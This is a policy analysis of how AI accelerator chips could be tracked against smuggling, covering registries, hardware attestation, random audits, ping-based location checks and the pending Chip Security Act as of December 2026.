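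The markings do help investigators afterward. A date or lot code can lead to the manufacturer's sales records and from there to the first buyer, but tracing the chip further takes records from every later seller, often in different countries. Ukraine records each part it recovers from the jet-powered drones, including serial numbers, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026). Ukrainian prosecutors have cataloged more than 16,000 foreign components from Russian weapons and sent 28 requests for legal assistance to other governments. Journalists have also traced suppliers, as in the Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone*.

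None of this kept the parts out of the drones, and the penalties have been small. Since January 2025, BIS has imposed six penalties on companies for exports to Russia, totaling $5.6 million.

A unique identity on every accelerator would shorten the search by pointing to the last registered holder, but investigators would still need the chip or at least its number. A drone carries its parts into the country that investigates them, whereas a smuggled accelerator may stay in a locked data center for as long as it is used. TechInsights found the TSMC dies in Huawei's processors because it could obtain a processor and take it apart.

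In October 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted 10 company leaders on allegations of smuggling military-grade chips from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China*, the orders allegedly misidentified the buyer as Taiwan's own defense research institute, and the chips left the island as "Made in Taiwan". Investigators believe the chips ended up with Chinese units that develop missiles and military radar.

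Before the manufacturer would ship these chips, the buyer had to state who would use them. The buyer named a defense institute, which is about as reassuring as any answer a chipmaker could get. The US sourcing rules would not have helped, because they test whether the seller is trustworthy, and here it was the customer who allegedly lied. The obvious check was to call the institute, using contact details found independently of the order, and ask whether it wanted the chips.

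### Why a holder might cooperate anyway

The contrast between cooperative buyers and adversarial holders can be overdrawn, because defense buyers also faced people determined to deceive them. Rogelio Vasquez had test reports edited, and Steve Kim forged tracing documents under a false name. Some of the lessons carry over directly, such as getting test reports from the laboratory itself and confirming documents with their supposed issuers.

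A seller of counterfeit chips eventually has to deliver them to a buyer who wants real ones, and that buyer may complain, as VisionTech's customers did. A smuggler's customer gets the chip they paid for, so they don't have the same reason to complain.

Gray-market buyers worry about fakes, so a registry that let anyone check whether an accelerator was genuine would help them spend tens of thousands of dollars per chip with more confidence. The registry should therefore not accept anonymous queries. If it also reported each query to the regulator, including who asked and about which chip, buyers would have to choose between risking a fake and risking discovery.

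A holder may also need things that only the manufacturer can provide, such as warranty repairs. A company in China can't openly send a banned server back to its maker, so it has to keep spares. If it runs 1,000 accelerators for four years and 5 percent fail each year, it needs about 200 spares, which add 20 percent to the cost of the chips. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so buyers already accept a much larger markup. Withholding warranty repairs is therefore weak leverage on its own, though expert help with a large cluster is harder to replace.

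Visits by the manufacturer are more promising. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to make sure the customer had installed the equipment properly. The inspection doesn't seem to have stopped the deal, since Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as allegedly diverted. Someone visiting to check the installation may not learn who really owns the servers.

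Software updates offer little leverage as long as one lawful customer can download a copy and pass it on. They would offer more if each chip had to prove its identity to receive its own update and soon lost much of its value without one. A holder who is satisfied with the current software could still refuse to have the chip identified.

Resale value gives holders little reason to cooperate with identification, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. Sellers advertise restricted Nvidia chips openly on social media, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Their need to advertise makes the market visible, and gray-market estimates would have little evidence without it.

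Cloud customers could be better placed to identify a chip. A company that rents out accelerators has to let outsiders run programs on them, and those programs could read a chip's identity if the chip was designed to reveal it. This wouldn't identify chips that a company uses only for its own models or rents only to customers it trusts.

The most persuasive reply is that most accelerators belong to companies with nothing of this kind to hide. Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled computing power is only about 3 percent of the world total. Large cloud companies have known addresses, published accounts and a constant need for new chips, so a regulator could make audits a condition of supply. The audits could be fairly small. If 3 percent of an operator's chips are missing and an auditor picks 100 entries from the registry at random, the chance of choosing at least one missing chip is

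1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The auditor has to choose chips to inspect from the registry rather than the racks, because a sample taken from the racks would never include a missing chip. The audit must also prevent the operator from substituting a decoy for the missing chip.

Such audits would narrow the search considerably, but a successful one shows only that a chip is gone, and the regulator would still have to look for it elsewhere. Company-1 also looked like a lawful operator, with purchase orders, leases and a warehouse full of what seemed to be servers. The regulator can make this kind of front more expensive by asking for hard-to-fake evidence, such as electricity bills that match the number of accelerators.

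### When the holder is a state

These replies are much weaker when the holder is a government, or a company that a government protects. A state can turn inspectors away at the border and issue a false end-user statement on genuine letterhead without fear of prosecution in its own courts. It can also afford spares, engineers to replace the manufacturer's support, and laboratories to try to extract a chip's secret key. Its military and intelligence services don't need outside cloud customers.

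A holder that does not want its chips identified can still have trouble getting them. Russia has had to buy chips through intermediaries, apparently including AI accelerators. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Each intermediary takes a share and gives another country a chance to intervene, if that country is willing.

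A state can also switch suppliers. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Chinese components made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics in Russia's older Geran-2 drone by May 2026. Russia can get these parts without the gray-market schemes that make Western ones more expensive. But in the two newer jet-powered models, US parts still accounted for more than 70 percent. Controls may therefore have pushed Russia away from US parts where it had adequate substitutes, but not yet in its newer designs. Controls on accelerators would put pressure on a state only as long as the available substitutes were clearly worse or too few.

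Under an international agreement, a government that wants others to comply has a reason to show that its declared accelerators are where it says they are, and it might let inspectors test them. It has no such reason to reveal undeclared ones. Inspectors could confirm each declared chip every year without learning whether the government had others elsewhere.

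## A procedure for AI accelerators, step by step

A regulator could combine the defense measures into one procedure that tracks each accelerator from wafer to disposal. Nobody appears to run the whole procedure yet, but current accelerators can perform part of it. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that would require some of the rest.

| Step | Defense measure it draws on | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
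|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enroll each die at wafer test | Metering of individual dies | The factory leaves out working dies | Counts of wafers, scrap and memory don't add up |
| 2. Bind the die to its package and board | SHIELD's dielet and its successors | Someone enrolls the wrong part or moves a die later | The die answers from a board that isn't in its record |
| 3. Enter the accelerator in a registry | GIDEP's shared database | Entries are missing, wrong or copied | One identity turns up in two places |
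| 4. Record every sale | Traceability under the DFARS clauses | The registered buyer is a front | The buyer lacks the money, space or electricity to use its chips |
| 5. Check identity on delivery | Inspection of incoming lots | The buyer signs for chips it has sent elsewhere | The chips never answer a check from the registered site |
| 6. Audit installed chips | Random sampling of lots | The holder prepares for the visit | Chips arrive shortly before the auditors |
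| 7. Record failure and scrapping | Scrap accounting at trusted foundries | The holder reports a working chip as destroyed | The "destroyed" chip answers a check |

### Enrolling the die and binding it to a board

At wafer test, the factory can record each die's position, as in passive metering. It could also have the die create a key pair then, as in EPIC, so that every working die could prove its identity before leaving the foundry. Waiting until the die is packaged may be easier for the factory, but until then the registry would have only a position, which someone could copy. In either case, the die should generate the private key itself so that nobody at the factory can keep a copy.

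The regulator must also decide who runs the enrollment equipment. The foundry's own staff would be cheapest, but the regulator wants to check their count. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* proposes neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing factory data without exposing trade secrets. It argues that no single technique gives enough protection and that the most critical chips should get the strictest checks.

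Secure enrollment is too expensive for many chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* gives the example of a secure programming room at a subcontractor, which can turn a $2 part into a $5 one. Even a hundred times that increase, $300, would be a small part of an accelerator's price.

The second step is to link the die to its package, its board and its server, since an inspector can find these. A server often holds eight accelerators. The simplest method is to list the ID numbers of all these parts in a database entry. A stronger method is to have the parts check each other when the server starts, and Semiconductor Engineering describes systems that do this.

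The strongest version would stop an accelerator from running on an unfamiliar board. This would make stolen parts less useful, but it would also hinder repairs. An operator with 100,000 accelerators, 5 percent of which need work each year, makes about 14 repairs a day, and each replacement board would need someone's permission. A better compromise is to let the accelerator run, report the mismatch at the next check, and give the operator a few days to record the repair.

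### Keeping the registry

Each entry would hold the accelerator's public key, wafer position, package and board numbers, holder, location and status. The manufacturer could keep these records, since it has most of them already, but the regulator would then depend on a company with an interest in selling more chips. A US government registry would avoid this problem, though other countries may not want the United States to have a list of their data centers. An international agreement would probably need a joint body to keep the registry. Whoever keeps it has to protect it, because spies and thieves could use it to locate valuable computers.

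Published proposals cover location checks in more detail than the registry. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends checking a chip's location by timing its replies and combining this with other measures, including a central chip registry. IAPS estimates that the timing checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over 500 servers, $1 million is $2,000 each, which might rent a small server for a few years but would not cover staff to investigate alerts.

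The database would be cheap too. Ten million entries of 10 kilobytes each would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Staff would cost much more. If 1 percent of those entries needed an hour of work each year, the registry would need about 55 full-time investigators, and more if some of them had to travel. Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for the full procedure.

### Recording every sale

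A registry can require holders to report a sale afterward or get approval beforehand. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the gap in its inventory, is a good argument for requiring approval. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity. Three weeks before that transfer, the United States had tightened its rules to block sales to companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Companies shipped them without a license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

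An accurate sales record would have listed all those deliveries, but it would have helped only if someone had compared the buyer's orders with its finances and asked who owned it.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Under an approval rule, a sale would take effect only after the seller and buyer had signed it and the registry had accepted it. Nvidia's listing could then have blocked its customers' resales to Megaspeed as well as its own sales. A seller could still hand over chips without telling the registry, but it would remain responsible for them at the next audit.

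The export rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 covers part of this procedure. According to McGuire, it requires a license to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The department can therefore examine a buyer in these countries before the chips leave.

### What accelerators can already prove

When a server arrives, the buyer should check every accelerator in it, not a sample. Electronic checks make this practical, and Nvidia's data center chips have had the features needed for them since the H100. Each chip gets its own key pair at the factory, and Nvidia signs a device certificate to confirm that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

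A check uses the same kind of challenge and response as SHIELD's dielet, but the chip returns a signed attestation report that also includes measurements of its firmware (built-in software). The buyer's computer verifies the signature against Nvidia's certificates, compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes, and checks whether Nvidia has revoked the certificate. The messages follow SPDM, an open industry protocol that other chipmakers also use.

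Nvidia built this feature for cloud customers, who want to know that a rented chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware before they send it confidential data. It suits a cooperative buyer very well. A regulator would find several things missing:

- The report contains no proof of location. A chip in Shenzhen gives the same answer as one in Singapore.
- The holder controls the power and the network connection, and can simply stop the chip from answering.
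- The certificate identifies the accelerator, but not the company using it.
- Some chips under export controls lack the secure area that holds the attestation keys, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026).

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract the key and defeat any location check that relies on it. They propose using a hardware fingerprint instead. In small tests, their prototype recognized previously seen chips with up to 100 percent accuracy.

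Those tests do not show how the method would work with millions of chips, but an audit is easier than a search of the whole registry. The auditor compares a chip's fingerprint with only one record, the registry entry for the chip it is supposed to be. If the fingerprints of two different chips match once in 10,000 comparisons, a random substitute has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. At the same rate, searching a million entries for an unknown chip would produce about 100 false matches.

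### Auditing 100,000 chips

Suppose an operator has 100,000 registered accelerators, and 1 percent are missing. An auditor who picks 300 entries at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks rises quickly as the missing share falls:

| Missing chips | Share of the registry | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
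| 1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 26,000 |

Audits therefore work well for catching large-scale diversion but poorly for catching the loss of a few servers. The size of the registry hardly affects the number of checks in the first two rows. Auditing an operator with a million chips, 1 percent of them missing, would also take about 300 checks.

These figures assume that the auditor chooses chips at random, which means visiting almost 300 different servers. Opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each would cover 304 chips, but it would be less likely to reveal missing ones, because chips usually disappear a whole server at a time. If 1 percent of the servers are gone, a sample of 38 has only about a 32 percent chance of including one of them.

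Auditing one site at a time has a similar weakness. Suppose the operator has 20 sites with 5,000 registered chips each, and all 1,000 missing chips belong to one site. An auditor who checks 300 chips at one random site will probably choose the wrong site and find nothing missing. Spreading the 300 checks evenly, with 15 at each site, gives the auditor about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

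An operator can also defeat the audit by changing the chips' recorded locations before each visit. Suppose it has two sites, A and B, and keeps 1,000 chips in a secret data center abroad. Before the auditors visit A in March, it records those chips as being at B. Before they visit B in September, it records them as being at A. Every chip on each sample list is present and responds correctly, so the auditors find none missing however many they check. If they count chips without testing identities, the operator can also truck the same servers from one site to the other.

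To prevent this, the registry has to freeze all recorded locations before anyone knows an audit is coming, and the auditors have to sample both sites at the same time. They can also ask to see any chip that the operator has recently moved.

Advance notice is even more damaging. A thousand accelerators fit in 125 servers, which a company could bring back from a neighboring country within a week. If the auditors also send the list of 300 chips ahead, the operator has to retrieve only about three. The auditors should therefore give little or no notice and draw the sample when they arrive. That requires a right of entry, which an operator could accept as a condition of buying the chips, but a foreign government could still block it.

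Once inside, the auditors need to disconnect each server from the network before testing its accelerators. Otherwise, software on the server could forward the challenge to a chip in another country and return a valid answer. The auditors must also expect some registered chips to be missing for innocent reasons, such as failure. If 5 percent of chips fail each year and the registry takes a month to record each failure, about 0.4 percent of its entries are wrong at any time, so a sample of 300 would include about one failed chip. Before treating that chip as smuggled, the auditors should require the operator to account for it, for example with a repair receipt.

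### Retiring a chip

An operator can hide the diversion of an accelerator by reporting the chip as broken. If 5,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips fail in a year and it reports 6,000 failures, it has 1,000 working chips to sell. The regulator could compare the operator's failure rate with those of similar sites, but a difference of one percentage point may only reflect hotter rooms or heavier use.

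The regulator therefore needs to see the chips. Operators could return failed accelerators to the manufacturer or destroy them in front of a witness. But a dead chip can't complete a challenge-response test, so the witness has to rely on a physical mark, which someone could copy onto another dead chip. The manufacturer could open a sample of returned packages and try to read the identity stored in each die's fuses. This is destructive, but the chips are already scrap.

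The registry should never delete a chip's entry. If an operator reports a chip as destroyed and it later responds to a check, the registry can use its key to identify who signed for the destruction. Keeping the entry also protects later buyers from recycled parts.

### Checking location from a distance

Visits are slow, so the United States has been considering ways to verify chips' locations over a network. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown's CSET, compared five categories of methods, according to Tavenner: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based checks, which time a signal's round trip to the chip. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides geolocation similarly, into asset-reported, topology-based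 and delay-based methods.

CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. GPS is much more precise than a ping, but IAPS considers it easier to fake.

A ping works because no signal can travel faster than light. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

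100 × *t* kilometers

away by fiber. Suppose a trusted "landmark" server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 8 milliseconds. The chip is within 800 kilometers, or 1,200 even if the signal went by radio at the full speed of light. The nearest part of mainland China or Hainan is more than 1,800 kilometers away, so the chip can't be there. As the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* explains, a cheater can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. Delay only widens the area where the chip might be, which is itself suspicious.

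The chip has to use its key to produce the timed reply. If it only signed a record of the exchange afterward, a decoy in Malaysia could send the quick reply and later get the signature from the real chip in China.

Timing is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out, and indirect cables or slow firmware could easily make the reply take longer than that. In Kuala Lumpur, a reply after 25 milliseconds would prove little, even if the chip were next door on a busy network. R Street Institute warns that smugglers could deliberately put chips where the estimate is ambiguous, and that attackers could overload the landmark servers or manipulate network delays.

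More landmarks would reduce the ambiguity. CSET's study gives a range of 39 to 500 landmarks, according to R Street Institute, and AI Frontiers cites earlier research that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. But landmarks can't locate an offline chip, which may be in a smuggler's data center, in a secure laboratory with no outside connection, or in a box waiting for installation. Someone has to visit to find out. A smuggler that uses a chip only for its own models loses little by keeping it offline.

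CSET considered implementing the chip's signature in software, firmware or hardware. Software is the cheapest but least secure option, while new hardware is the most secure but doesn't cover chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. A former Intel firmware engineer, quoted by AI Frontiers, did not expect this to be much work for Nvidia.

The R Street Institute objects that a network path to the chip's secure area would create a new way to attack it and defeat its purpose. This objection seems too strong, since attestation reports already leave the chip through the server and travel over networks. But code that must respond quickly to outside messages could have flaws, and a flaw in a mandatory update would affect every accelerator that installed it. The chipmaker should let independent researchers attack the update before releasing it.

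CSET also simulated the cost of the two remaining methods in more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This strongly favors pings for routine checks, because a landmark can ping thousands of chips for the price of one flight. However, the scenarios are combinations of assumptions, not observed smuggling, and a technique that reliably defeated pings would change the comparison. CSET recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on alerts. Its researchers expect location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they say nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

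### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories and required them to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the deadlines, all but the last of which run from the day the bill becomes law:

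| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the March deadlines, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030, if at all. The Commerce Department could move faster. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that could be in place in about a year, which suggests the first deadline is realistic.

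The mechanism has to enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable with techniques feasible when the bill becomes law. It may use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and pings. The attestations here are statements by the company, not signed reports from the chip. If Commerce accepts such statements alone, the rule would do little to stop a front like Company-1 in the Super Micro case, which allegedly had false leases to support its story.

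The inspection option is also weak. The March text calls for "periodic" audits, which, Rehman points out, need not be random or short-notice. Commerce could require random or short-notice visits when it writes the rules, and the audit calculations depend on them.

The bill only partly creates a registry. It would let Commerce record the location and end user of every exported chip, but would not require it to. Rehman wants this to be mandatory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. Even then, the security requirement would apply only to chips that are exported, reexported or transferred abroad. It would not cover accelerators that stay in the United States, or those already overseas unless they change hands.

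### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, replied in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him otherwise in technical discussions. He summarized their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

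Nvidia's products support Foster's secondhand account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for non-U.S. "neocloud" customers, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. That decision is hard to reconcile with the association's word "infeasible," although the association is right that nobody has tested mandatory tracking on a large scale against smugglers. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

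Nvidia has also changed its account of the problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said on a trip to Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," as Transformer reported. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

Other critics worry about surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in government backdoor, because a location check does not decrypt anything. It suggests on-site audits for data centers with no outside connection.

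Leaving the data with companies protects customers' privacy, but it also lets the seller decide whether its own customer looks suspicious. In the Super Micro case, people on the seller's side allegedly organized the diversion. McGuire thinks the Megaspeed affair shows the risk of relying on private companies to enforce export controls. Commerce could reduce this risk by checking a random sample of the companies' data and hiding a few test cases in it. This would not require a live feed of every chip's location.

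Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the harder problem that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore may be serving a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. To tell which, the regulator would need the sales record, the cloud provider's customer records or both. The November export rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of large numbers of these chips, but a location check can't show whether anyone is obeying it.

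Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would go further in 2027 by introducing a bill requiring a license to operate advanced chips, with the license verified before a chip could connect. This would make a missing chip harder to use as well as easier to notice, but the license check would need protection from a holder who controls the server.

### Status in December 2026

By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense authorization act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

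Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last holdout, first signaled his support on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense package, and Faisal reported on December 4 that the full package could appear within days. In its current form, the Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. On December 5, McGuire expected Congress to pass all three bills by the end of the year, but the Act was not yet law, and its final wording could still differ from the March version.
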